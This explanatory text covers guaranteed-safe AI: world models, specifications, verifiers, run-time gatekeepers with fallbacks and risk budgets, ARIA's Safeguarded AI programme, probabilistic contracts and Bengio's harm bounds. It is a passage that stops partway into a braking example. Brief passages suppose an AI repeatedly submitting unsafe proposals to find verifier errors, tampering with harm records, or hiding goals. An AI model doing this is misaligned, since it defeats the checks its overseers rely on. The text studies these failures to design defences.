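π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)

Its input is the sequence of past observations and actions, (O × A)*, followed by the latest observation. Its output is a probability distribution over the actions, and Δ(A) is the set of all such distributions. Even the tank's repaired controller needs the history, because it keeps sending the shut command once it has started, so its next action depends on whether it has already sent that command.

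The world model is a function

m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

The world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and state. If the set contains only one distribution, m is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set is a *credal set*, which modellers use when the evidence doesn't justify any single distribution. The tank's model, which allows a range of inflows, uses a credal set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would include a class of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to confirm safety for all of them.

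The set of distributions depends only on the current state and action, so the distribution chosen at one step does not restrict the choice at the next. Suppose a robot is safe around a person who always passes on the left, and around one who always passes on the right, but not around one who switches sides. If the model allows either side at each step, the proof must also cover a person who switches. To exclude that case, the modeller has to include the person's habit in the state.

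The safety specification is a function

ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]

Π is the set of all policies and M is the set of all world models, so ψ gives each policy a score in each model. The definition leaves open whether a high score is good or bad, and how to get one number from a set of distributions. For a guarantee, the natural score is the highest probability of failure under any choice of distributions from m. Because ψ scores a whole policy, it can also express properties like noninterference, which aren't true or false of a single run. Dalrymple and colleagues want the score to have a limit, so that a system can satisfy its specification completely and has less pressure to optimise further.

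The verifier is an algorithm

V : Π × M → P([0, 1])

The verifier V computes or estimates ψ(π, m) and returns a set of numbers in which the score should lie. The GS AI system combines π, m, ψ and V, provided that V(π, m) lies in a permissible set. For example, if people accept a risk of up to 0.02, every number in the set V returns must be 0.02 or less.

A proof also needs a starting state and a soundness requirement, which these symbols leave out. Without a starting state, nobody can calculate the probability of failing within ten steps. The tank proof, for instance, assumed that filling starts from empty. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), calls for guarantees that hold for an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. Without a soundness requirement, the formal definition allows an algorithm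 that returns 0 for every policy, and every system would pass.

### A reversed condition

A footnote to the formal definition allows a verifier that never finishes and keeps improving its estimate. Its answer then also depends on the running time t, and the footnote requires that

V(π, m, t) ⊆ V(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′

This means every number in an earlier answer must also be in all later ones, so the set can grow but never shrink. A verifier that starts with "between 0.01 and 0.03" could never narrow this to "between 0.014 and 0.016". More computation could also turn a pass into a fail, because a set inside the permissible range might later grow beyond it. The inclusion is almost certainly reversed. For estimates that become more accurate, the later set should lie inside the earlier one: V(π, m, t′) ⊆ V(π, m, t).

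The corrected condition is stronger than an asymptotic guarantee normally is. If the sets also close in on the true score, so that it is the only number they all share, then every set contains it, including the first. People can therefore stop the verifier at any time and rely on its latest answer. A typical sampling method instead returns a single number that moves up and down as it approaches the true score, and a series of different single numbers isn't nested in either direction. The corrected footnote therefore excludes many methods that the prose definition allows.

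### The four obligations

Anyone who claims that a policy is safe in this sense has to

1. show that the world model covers every effect relevant to the specification, and overapproximates what it cannot describe exactly;
2. state in the specification what counts as failure and how much risk is acceptable;
3. prove that the verifier is sound, so that the true score always lies in the set it returns;
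4. run the verifier and show that the result is permissible.

A model *overapproximates* the world if, for every state and action, the real distribution is one of those in the model's set. The real probability of failure then cannot exceed the highest one in the model:

P(failure in the world) ≤ highest P(failure) that m allows

Adding more distributions to the set can only raise the right-hand side, so a model that is too wide can make a safe policy look unsafe, but never the reverse. If the tank's model allowed inflows of up to 6 centimetres per second, the verifier would reject the controller even if the real inflow never passed 2. A system with a very wide model may do almost nothing. The words "if feasible" in the prose definition are a weak point, because wherever the model doesn't overapproximate, the inequality can fail and the proof is only about the model. The verifier can't determine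 whether a given model contains the truth, which is an empirical question.

Failure is harder to define for people than for tanks. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues say that an event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than some default, and an alternative would have led to a better one. In an example specification from the ARIA thesis, the test is instead whether the person would have escaped harm if the AI had done nothing. Suppose a medical AI chooses a drug that adds one year to a patient's life, when the standard treatment would have added five. The AI has harmed the patient if the default is the standard treatment, but has helped compared with doing nothing. A verifier could prove a bound under either definition, so anyone judging the proof has to check which one it uses.

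The accepted level of risk can be part of the specification, as in the prose definition, or part of the permissible set, as in the formal one. Either works, provided that somebody sets the level before seeing the verifier's result.

### Two actions and a permitted risk of 0.02

Suppose a system must complete a 10-step job, and the specification allows a failure probability of at most 0.02 for the whole job. The system can take action A at every step or action B at every step, and a single failure ruins the job. The world model gives only a range for each action's failure probability per step. If that probability is p, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰.

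| Action | Failure probability per step | Failure probability over 10 steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 to 0.004 | 0.010 to 0.039 | Refused |
| B | 0.0005 to 0.0015 | 0.005 to 0.015 | Permitted |

The score is the worst case, which is 0.039 for A and 0.015 for B, so only B passes.

The refusal doesn't show that A is dangerous. If A's true failure probability is 0.001 per step, its total is 0.010, which is below the worst case that the verifier accepted for B. The developer could get A approved with evidence that it fails with probability at most 0.002 per step, which would lower its worst case to 0.0198.

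A's range of 0.010 to 0.039 in the model reflects ignorance about the world, so more computation will not narrow it. The set that the verifier returns reflects how far it has got in calculating one number, A's worst case. The verifier can refuse A once it has established that this number is between 0.03 and 0.05, but it cannot yet permit B if it has only established that B's worst case is between 0.01 and 0.03.

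B passes by a small margin, which even a little doubt about the model can remove. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if a model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 10 steps, the probability that the model is wrong at some point can be as high as about 0.010. Adding this to B's 0.015 gives 0.025, which is over the limit.

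### Levels of model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Intuitions of human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned distribution over causal models, with checks against human-made ones | Natural language, which a black-box AI interprets | Standard set of tests |
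| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Random tests from a template |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all with a human audit | The same search, using the system's internal states |
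| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input in infinite time |
| 7 | | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Level 6 combined with the search from level 5 |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including a proof that it is zero |
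| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

A *sound bound* is a number that the true probability of failure, as the model defines it, cannot exceed. The step from level 9 to level 10 matters little for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of code can check such a proof, so people need to understand only the checker.

The ARIA thesis counts verifiers at level 7 and above as GS AI. Verifier levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, which the approach is meant to go beyond. For world models, the thesis aims at levels 2 to 4. A level 1 simulator is a poor candidate because nobody can inspect it to see whether it covers the relevant effects. Specifications first appear in a formal language at level 3. One system can mix levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

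Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models that engineers write by hand too highly. They place these models on level 4 or 5, and their examples include epidemic simulators. But nobody has derived an epidemic simulator from the laws of physics, so by the paper's own descriptions it belongs on level 3 at best.

### Whether an asymptotic guarantee is enough

Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. But their definition also includes asymptotic guarantees, which are typical of levels 6 and 7.

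The difference matters because a system has to act after a finite time. An algorithm that returns 0 for a billion years and the correct answer after that has an asymptotic guarantee. Real methods are much better, but the guarantee alone doesn't distinguish them from this algorithm. Suppose a level 7 verifier has run for an hour and estimates B's worst case at 0.015. Without a bound on the remaining error, the true value could be 0.039. A level 8 verifier might also give a bound of 0.004 on the error, and then B passes.

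The two passages are consistent if the definition marks the boundary of a research field and the demand for level 8 is a standard for deployment. Asymptotic methods attract researchers because they suit neural networks that approximate Bayesian inference, as in Yoshua Bengio's approach to building world models. ARIA's programme moved in the same direction within months. Dalrymple reports that it first sought only sound bounds, then also accepted "merely asymptotic" guarantees if the method includes adversarial training. That is a reasonable way to fund research, but it means that a regulator can't tell from the label "guaranteed safe" whether there is a bound. Anyone judging a level 6 or 7 result should treat it as a very thorough test.

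### Checking a policy once or checking every action

A developer can verify a policy before deploying it. The proof then has to cover every history the policy might meet, but the verifier can take weeks. Alternatively, the verifier can check each action the AI proposes at run time, in the current situation, and the system carries it out only if the action passes. Dalrymple and colleagues count both approaches as guaranteed safe (GS) AI.

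Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the paper, gave the example of an AI that plans power infrastructure when he and co-author Nora Ammann appeared on The Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Guaranteed Safe AI?*). The verifier might show that a plan has a one in a million chance of violating the specification. According to the ARIA thesis, run-time checks are particularly useful where proving every case in advance would take exponential computation. But then the verifier has to keep up with the system in real time.

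The formal definition scores policies rather than single actions, so a run-time guarantee must also apply to a policy. That policy combines the AI, the verifier and whatever the system does when the verifier rejects an action. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of ARIA's thesis, Ammann similarly describes certifying a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller as a single unit.

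The verifier may reject an action because the action is too risky or because the verifier ran out of time before finding a proof. Doing nothing instead can be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller can't safely be switched off in traffic. The system therefore needs a fallback policy that takes it to a safe state. Because the fallback has to work when run-time verification has failed, developers must prove it safe at design time. Run-time checking still requires a design-time proof, but the proof can be about a much simpler policy, since the fallback can be slow and wasteful as long as it is safe.

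A series of actions can also be unsafe even if each one is safe by itself. Suppose the water in the tank is at 196 centimetres and the AI proposes to fill for one more second. The water rises to at most 198, below the rim at 200, so a verifier that checks only one second ahead approves the action. But the valve takes 3 seconds to close, during which the water can rise another 6 centimetres, to 204. After the approved action, the controller can no longer guarantee that the tank won't overflow.

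The verifier should instead ask whether the fallback, which is to send the shut command and keep sending it, would still work after the proposed action. It works from any level up to 194 centimetres. The sensor can be off by 5 centimetres and the water can rise by 2 in a second, so the verifier can approve another second of filling at any reading up to 187. The proof for the whole sequence is then an induction:

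- At the start the tank is empty, so the fallback works.
- If the verifier approves an action, the fallback still works afterwards.
- If the verifier approves nothing, the system uses the fallback, which works.

The condition that the fallback works from the current state is an invariant, and it has the same role as the invariant φ in a proof about a single component.

A verifier that works with probabilities must also track the risk it has already allowed. In the example with two actions, a verifier that compares each step separately with the limit of 0.02 would approve action A ten times, because each use carries a risk of only 0.004. The total risk could then reach 0.039, almost twice the limit.

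A risk budget prevents this. Suppose the system can abandon the job before any step, and that this fallback fails with probability at most 0.004. The budget starts at 0.02. The verifier approves an action only if its worst-case risk at this step plus the fallback's risk fits within the remaining budget, then subtracts the action's risk. The first A needs 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.008, so it passes and leaves 0.016. After four such steps the budget is 0.004, which covers only the fallback, so the verifier refuses a fifth. The total risk is at most 4 × 0.004 + 0.004 = 0.02. With B, the system can finish all ten steps. The run-time check is more flexible than the design-time verdict on A because it allows a few risky steps where they are most useful.

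Run-time checking is more sensitive to errors in the verifier. Suppose a verifier wrongly approves one unsafe action in a thousand, at random. If an AI keeps submitting different unsafe proposals, it has about a 63% chance of getting one approved within a thousand attempts. A capable AI might do better by looking for the verifier's mistakes. A sound verifier makes no such mistakes, but the AI could still exploit errors in the world model.

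Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making verification easier by proving safety only for a limited time, after which the system must be verified again or go into a safe mode. A time-limited proof needs the same care as a proof about a single step. Proving that the tank won't overflow in the next 10 seconds is of little use if the water is at 199 centimetres and still rising when the time is up. The proof should also show that the safe mode will work from whatever state the system is in at that point.

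### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme set out in 2024 to build a run-time check of this kind, which Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. One set of AI models would help experts write the world model and the specification. Another would search for proofs of probabilistic bounds, and a formally verified checker would confirm the proofs. A training process would then turn a powerful model into a neural network that is easier to verify. The programme aimed to outperform existing operations in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

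Most of this plan has since changed. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, for which it had set aside £18 million. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the gatekeeper needed would soon emerge without a dedicated team to develop them. ARIA moved the money to the programme's tools for writing models and checking proofs, and wanted to extend those tools from control systems to software, hardware and multi-agent systems.

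ARIA then dropped the planned second phase, on applications in physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, explains that the gatekeeper was meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface, but that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, and it ends in late 2027.

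By December 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page describes a rolling call for more teams, which will work in eight-week sprints while a separate red team attacks what they have verified.

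The other results are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including work by Capucci, Myers and Staton. Together, the projects are supposed to produce one dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates. The start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA says it is still building and testing the toolkit, and it lists no gatekeeper in use in any physical system.

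Cybersecurity is a much easier setting for the world-model claim. In Dalrymple and colleagues' description of how to prove that an AI has translated a program correctly, the world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. The original thesis called for models of the physical environment because a specification about inputs and outputs alone cannot express physical safety. The eight projects can therefore show whether AI makes proofs easy enough to produce for wide use, but they will provide little evidence about whether anyone can model a power grid or a hospital well enough for a gatekeeper to rely on.

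## Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

A claim that a system is safe can take four forms, which differ in how much we can conclude from them. The tank illustrates all four.

| Guarantee | Example for the tank | What one may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | In no run that the model allows does the water pass the rim | Failure is impossible while the model's assumptions hold |
| Sound bound | The water passes the rim in at most 1 fill in 10,000 | The probability of failure in the model is no higher |
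| Statistical bound | After 30,000 test fills without an overflow, the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence | The bound comes from a method that is wrong at most 1 time in 20, and it covers only fills like those in the test |
| Asymptotic estimate | The estimate is 1 in 10,000 and will approach the true value with more computation | Nothing definite about the present error |

Deterministic guarantees are most useful against attackers, who search for an input that makes a system fail instead of drawing inputs at random. If a lock opens for one wrong code in a billion, a random wrong code is very unlikely to open it, but a burglar who has found such a code can open it every time. A sound bound on the probability of failure can also cover attackers, provided that in the model the attacker chooses the inputs and only what the attacker cannot control, such as a secret key, is random.

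Statistical bounds are often the only option for a part that nobody can analyse, and they are useful as long as conditions stay close to those of the test.

Composition and world models can each deliver all four forms of guarantee. Checking an opaque controller against a world model gives a deterministic guarantee if the model allows a range of inflows without assigning them probabilities. Contracts between components can include probabilities. Testers can obtain a statistical bound for a single component or for a whole policy in a simulated world, and either approach may rely on an inference algorithm that converges only in the limit.

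Whether a guarantee is deterministic or probabilistic depends largely on the facts available. If a tank's valve sticks at random, nobody can prove that the tank never overflows. Engineers can still prove that it never overflows as long as the valve closes within 3 seconds, but the chance of failure is now part of that assumption. When a safety claim says "never", it is therefore useful to check whether any of its assumptions sometimes fail, and how often.

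### How other components change a failure rate

Deterministic contracts compose freely because they cover every input that satisfies their assumptions. If the valve always closes within 3 seconds when the shut command stays on, it doesn't matter which controller sends the command or how often. A measured failure rate is an average over the test inputs, so it may not hold in the finished system, where other components determine the inputs.

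Suppose the valve sticks once in 100,000 closings when it is cold and once in 10 when it is hot. During testing it is hot in 9 closings out of 10,000, so it sticks in about 1 closing in 10,000. An engineer then installs a controller that fills the tank in short bursts, which heats the valve, so the valve is now hot in half of its closings. The same valve now sticks in about 1 closing in 20, 500 times the rate measured in testing.

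*Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2010) presented the first fully automatic method for proving probabilistic contracts about systems that combine chance with choices the model leaves open. These contracts have the form "if this component is part of a system in which A holds with probability at least p, then G holds with probability at least q", where A and G are safety properties. An *adversary* is a rule that settles all the open choices and may take the whole history into account. The contract must hold for every adversary, whereas a test examines only one way of using the component.

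A could be that the valve stays cold throughout a fill. If A holds with probability at least 0.999 and each fill has one closing, the valve sticks with probability at most about 0.00011, of which 0.0001 comes from hot closings. The controller's designer then has to prove that the controller keeps the valve cold with probability at least 0.999. The controller that fills in bursts does not meet this requirement.

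Kwiatkowska and colleagues illustrate their basic rule with a controller that shuts down a device. The controller should send a warning first, but omits it with probability 0.2. The device always powers down correctly after a warning, and does so 90% of the time without one. The proof has two steps:

1. The controller warns before shutdown with probability at least 0.8, whatever happens around it.
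2. If the device receives a warning before shutdown with probability at least 0.8, it powers down correctly with probability at least 0.98.

To check the second step, a computer solves a linear program to search for an adversary that warns the device at least 80% of the time but still makes it fail more than 2% of the time. No such adversary exists, because the device fails in at most a tenth of the 20% of cases without a warning. The whole system therefore works with probability at least 0.98, and the proof doesn't require analyzing both components together.

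Circular contracts are harder to handle with probabilistic guarantees. In the deterministic case, the proof relied on no component being able to be the first to break its guarantee. A guarantee of "at least 0.98" describes all runs together, so no single moment in a single run can violate it, and that argument has no direct counterpart. The circular rule of Kwiatkowska and colleagues instead requires one component to meet a guarantee without any assumption. The proof assumes that guarantee to establish one for the other component, then assumes this second guarantee to show that the first component meets the final property.

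The compositional method needed much less computation than ordinary verification. For a protocol in which three processes must agree on a value, ordinary verification took more than five hours in one setting, while the compositional method found the same probability in 30 seconds. The standard tool could build the largest version of the model, which had about two billion states, but could not check it. The compositional method finished in under eight minutes.

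Some of the bounds were very loose, however. For a protocol that a new computer uses to choose a network address, the true worst-case probability of error in one setting was about one in a billion, but the compositional bound was nine in a million. Such a bound is sound, but it could lead a regulator to reject a good system. Kwiatkowska and colleagues suggest also computing a lower bound on the worst-case probability. They take the worst behaviour that the proof found for one component, run it against the full model of the other, and calculate the resulting probability of error. If the two bounds are far apart, the high upper bound may be due to the proof method rather than a flaw in the system.

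People also had to write the assumptions by hand. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) introduced an algorithm that learns them automatically. *Compositional Probabilistic Verification through Multi-Objective Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2013) added more proof rules.

### Adding and multiplying small probabilities

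There is a simpler way to combine contracts that may fail. Suppose a vehicle's safety proof uses twenty contracts, each of which fails with probability at most 0.0001 per journey. On any journey where all twenty hold, the deterministic proof applies and the vehicle is safe. An accident therefore requires at least one contract to fail, and the probability of that is at most

20 × 0.0001 = 0.002

This is the *union bound*. It holds however the failures are related, so nobody has to show that they are independent. Even if they were independent, the result would fall only to 0.001998.

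Each component's bound of 0.0001 must hold in the assembled vehicle, where its inputs come from the other components. The total covers only one journey, and over 500 journeys the union bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

The union bound can also ignore useful information. For the controller and the device, it gives an upper bound of 0.2 on the probability of failure, because it counts every missing warning as a failure of the whole system. The contracts of Kwiatkowska and colleagues gave a bound of 0.02, because they account for the fact that the device usually works without a warning.

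Independence between failures matters much more when a system has a backup and fails only if both components fail. Dalrymple and colleagues note that two redundant components that each fail at a rate of at most 1/n will both fail at a rate of at most 1/n² if their failures are independent. Their examples are self-driving cars that detect objects with several kinds of sensor, and groups of AI models that screen for malicious inputs.

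Take two sensors that each fail once in 1,000 uses. If they fail independently, they fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a shared cause, such as fog, that disables both. The shared cause alone makes both fail once in 10,000 uses:

0.1 × 0.001 + 0.0009 × 0.0009 ≈ 0.000101

This is about a hundred times the rate for independent failures. Even if one failure in a thousand has a shared cause, the combined rate doubles to two in a million. If nobody knows how the failures are related, the best available bound is one in 1,000, the same as for a single sensor, because the two might always fail together. AI models trained on similar data are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so independence is especially doubtful for a group of them.

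A formal proof can still have this problem. Kwiatkowska and colleagues combine two components by multiplying the probabilities of their random steps, which makes those steps independent by definition. To represent fog, the modeller has to add the weather as a third component that affects both sensors. If the modeller leaves it out, the proof can still be valid and give a failure probability of one in a million.

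### What a test without failures shows

One can put a number on the "probably" in the claim by Dalrymple and colleagues about the car that drives a million miles. If the true rate is p failures per mile and failures occur independently, the probability of seeing none in n miles is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

A car that fails once per million miles on average has a probability of e⁻¹, or about 37%, of driving a million miles without failure. Passing that test therefore supports a failure rate below one per million miles with only 63% confidence. For 95% confidence, e⁻ᵖⁿ must be 0.05, where p is the failure rate per mile and n is the number of miles driven, which makes pn about 3. So at 95% confidence, a million miles without failure supports a bound of three failures per million miles, and a bound of one requires three million miles without failure.

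The same calculation shows that testing can do little for very rare disasters. Russell's limit for human extinction is one in 100 million per year, and supporting it by testing alone would take 300 million years of operation without a failure.

Combining statistical bounds also lowers confidence, because each bound may be wrong. Suppose testers establish all twenty of the vehicle's contracts at 95% confidence. If the tests are independent, the confidence that all twenty bounds are correct is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Without independence, it could be zero. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), a tool that combines proofs with tests, multiplies confidences in this way under the stated assumption that the evidence is independent.

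To reach 95% confidence overall without assuming independence, each bound needs 99.75% confidence, which takes about 60,000 tests of each component without a failure. But 1,500 journeys of the whole vehicle without a failure would support the same bound of 0.002 with 95% confidence, and would give the components realistic inputs. So splitting a system into parts is a poor way to get a statistical bound if every part has to be tested from scratch. It becomes worthwhile when engineers can prove some of the contracts, or when component tests are much cheaper.

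### Worst cases over credal sets

In the ten-step job, the verifier found the worst case over a credal set by taking each action's highest failure probability at every step. When the state of the world changes along the way, it works backwards from the end. If the policy takes action a in state s, the worst-case probability of failing within k steps is

W(s, k) = max over P in m(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × W(s′, k − 1)

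The sum runs over the possible next states s′. W is 1 in a failed state, and W(s, 0) is 0 in any other state. At every step, the maximum corresponds to the least favourable distribution that the model allows.

As with the robot and the person who switches sides, this bound can be very pessimistic when the same unknown quantity matters at several steps. Suppose a system fails if a coin lands heads and then tails, and the probability of heads is known only to lie between 0.1 and 0.9. If the model allows this probability to change between tosses, the worst-case probability of failure is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the probability of heads is a fixed p, the probability of failure is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25.

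*Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) extends the contracts of Kwiatkowska and colleagues to both kinds of uncertainty. The rules carry over to fixed unknown quantities, but checking the individual contracts becomes computationally much harder. The paper proves the rules sound for credal sets under two conditions.

One condition is that the choice of distribution may depend on the history. If a proof about the valve assumes that its unknown failure probability is always the same in a given valve state, the proof may no longer hold when the valve is combined with the controller. The same valve state can then occur with different controller states, and the model may allow a different failure probability for each, which the proof does not cover.

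The other condition is that each set must be *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed. Suppose a part has only two possible failure probabilities in the model, 0.1 if it is good and 0.9 if it is bad. In the combined system, a random event in another component might determine which applies. Considered alone, the part could then have a failure probability of 0.5, which its contract never covered. The remedy is to add all the mixtures to the set before proving the contract. This is safe, but some contracts may no longer hold.

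The world models in the formal definition of guaranteed-safe AI allow a new choice at every step, so these rules suit them as long as their sets are convex. Some tools use a common shortcut and describe the combined system by giving each outcome its own range of probabilities. This discards the connections between outcomes and allows distributions that the components could never produce. Mertens and colleagues show that a property proved from the contracts can be false in this simplified model even though it holds in the exact combination. An engineer who gets contradictory answers from two tools should therefore check how each combines the components.

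### Bengio's bounds on harm

A worst case over a credal set gives an absurd theory of the world as much influence as a plausible one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how a run-time check could instead learn from data which theories to consider.

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee in which one member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which one. Suppose nine of ten members put the probability of harm from an action at 0.001, and the tenth puts it at 0.3. The average is about 0.03, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. Using the highest estimate is always safe, but it lets any member who exaggerates the risk block every action. They therefore combine each theory's prediction of harm with the theory's posterior probability.

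Their first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the true theory is on a countable list of distinct theories and has a prior probability above zero. Write w for a theory's posterior and h for the probability of harm it predicts. The check picks the cautious theory c for which w × h is highest. With enough data, the true theory t has the highest posterior of all, and then

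w(t) × h(c) ≥ w(c) × h(c) ≥ w(t) × h(t)

Dividing by w(t) gives h(c) ≥ h(t), so the cautious theory does not underestimate the danger. But the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough, so the guarantee is asymptotic. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent, because its own actions affect what it observes next.

The second theorem drops that assumption and gives a bound that holds from the start. It relies on the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. Bengio and colleagues compare one divided by this posterior to the price of a share that doesn't rise on average. The probability that such a price ever multiplies by 20 is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise buying the share and waiting for that rise would be profitable on average.

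Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 0.05. With probability at least 95%, the true theory's posterior never falls below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. The check keeps every theory whose posterior is above a threshold α set just under this value. (The exact rule keeps a few more theories.) So with probability at least 95%, the highest probability of harm predicted by any kept theory is an upper bound on the true probability, at all times and for all actions at once. The check rejects an action if this bound is too high.

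This guarantee works like a statistical bound with confidence 1 − δ. If the check permits a risk of C per action, the probability that an approved action causes harm is at most C + δ. Claiming a risk of at most one in a million therefore requires a δ below one in a million, which in this example means a threshold α of about one in a billion. Realistic world models require a far smaller threshold. If the prior halves with each bit in a theory's description and the true theory takes 1,000 bits, α has to be below 10⁻³⁰² even for 95% confidence. At such a threshold, almost any strange theory that predicts harm could block an action.

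Both theorems also require the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and colleagues show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories that are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, such as 60% heads and 40% heads. The posterior swings forever between near certainty in one false theory and near certainty in the other.

Bengio and colleagues tested this with an "exploding bandit", a game with ten actions whose rewards depend on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values. The agent learns from its rewards which of the 1,024 possible lists is likely to be the true one. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so seeking high rewards puts the agent at risk of an explosion. They ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps for each setting.

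With α close to 0, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. For values in between, the check did about as well as one that averaged over the theories. A check based on the first theorem was about as cautious as one with a low α, although the game violates that theorem's assumptions. When the permitted risk was 0.1 per action, many agents died even when the check used the true theory. That is unsurprising, because 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 0.93 probability of causing at least one explosion.

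The experiment also shows why an average success rate can be misleading. For large α, the bound was correct far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound usually underestimated the danger, so most of the correct bounds must have come from less dangerous actions. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001.

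An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. One theory is that a signal means harm occurred, and another is that it means someone recorded harm. The two theories make the same predictions until the recording first fails, so data cannot distinguish them before then. With a small enough α, the check very probably keeps both theories. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the check can block the first attempt to tamper.

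Bengio and colleagues left several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution and how to compute the posterior. They suggest training a neural network to approximate the posterior, but their theorems assume the exact one, and an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### From bounding harm to training an honest predictor

Bengio now pursues this research as scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's plan for a system that understands the world without preferring any outcome. The system would predict whether statements are true, and could check whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that this approach needs no mathematical formula for harm. The system would work with descriptions in ordinary language, and an ambiguous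 description would make its answer less certain, so the check would probably reject the action.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives the mathematical case for the predictor. The 2024 theorems limit how far a check underestimates the danger of an action, but the newer paper's guarantee concerns the chance that training produces a predictor with hidden goals, whose answers cause more harm than an honest predictor's would. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the probability of such a system achieving a difficult and harmful goal is exponentially small, though not zero.

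That result depends on harmful predictors being rare among those that training could produce. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with their own goals make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors. That isn't enough on its own, because training doesn't pick predictors at random, and harmful ones might be common among those that predict well. The 2026 paper therefore requires them to be rare at every level of training error. This is an assumption about how developers initialise and train the network, and somebody has to establish it for each real system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* calls its arguments "semi-formal", and LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions. Bengio expects that the first working versions probably won't meet all the conditions.

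Even a predictor that meets these conditions can be wrong. The paper defines safety relative to the exact posterior rather than the truth, and excludes harm that results from too little data or computation. If the data make a dangerous action look safe, an honest predictor will report that it is safe. The cautious theories of 2024 were meant to catch this error, so a run-time check would need both kinds of guarantee. The new guarantee also covers only a single predictor, and the paper leaves open whether it holds when several interact.

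## A worked example with automatic emergency braking

The safety case for a single car can combine several of these guarantees. Vin and colleagues used their tool ScenicProver, which combines proofs with tests, to analyse a simplified car with automatic emergency braking. Their safety case can be stated in terms of understood components or in terms of world models and verifiers. Seshia, one of the colleagues, has worked on both approaches.

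Vin and colleagues imagine a regulator who requires a car to stay more than a given distance from the car ahead, in at least a given share of cases and with a given confidence. They set the distance at 5 metres and calculated the share. Under the actual American standard, vehicles must be able to avoid hitting a lead vehicle at speeds up to 62 miles per hour, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. This main requirement does not specify a share of cases.

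### The car and its contracts

The car measures the distance ahead with a radar, a laser and a camera that relies on machine learning. A median filter passes on the middle of the three readings. An ordinary controller uses that reading to hold a target distance, and a safety filter overrides it with full braking when the car gets too close.

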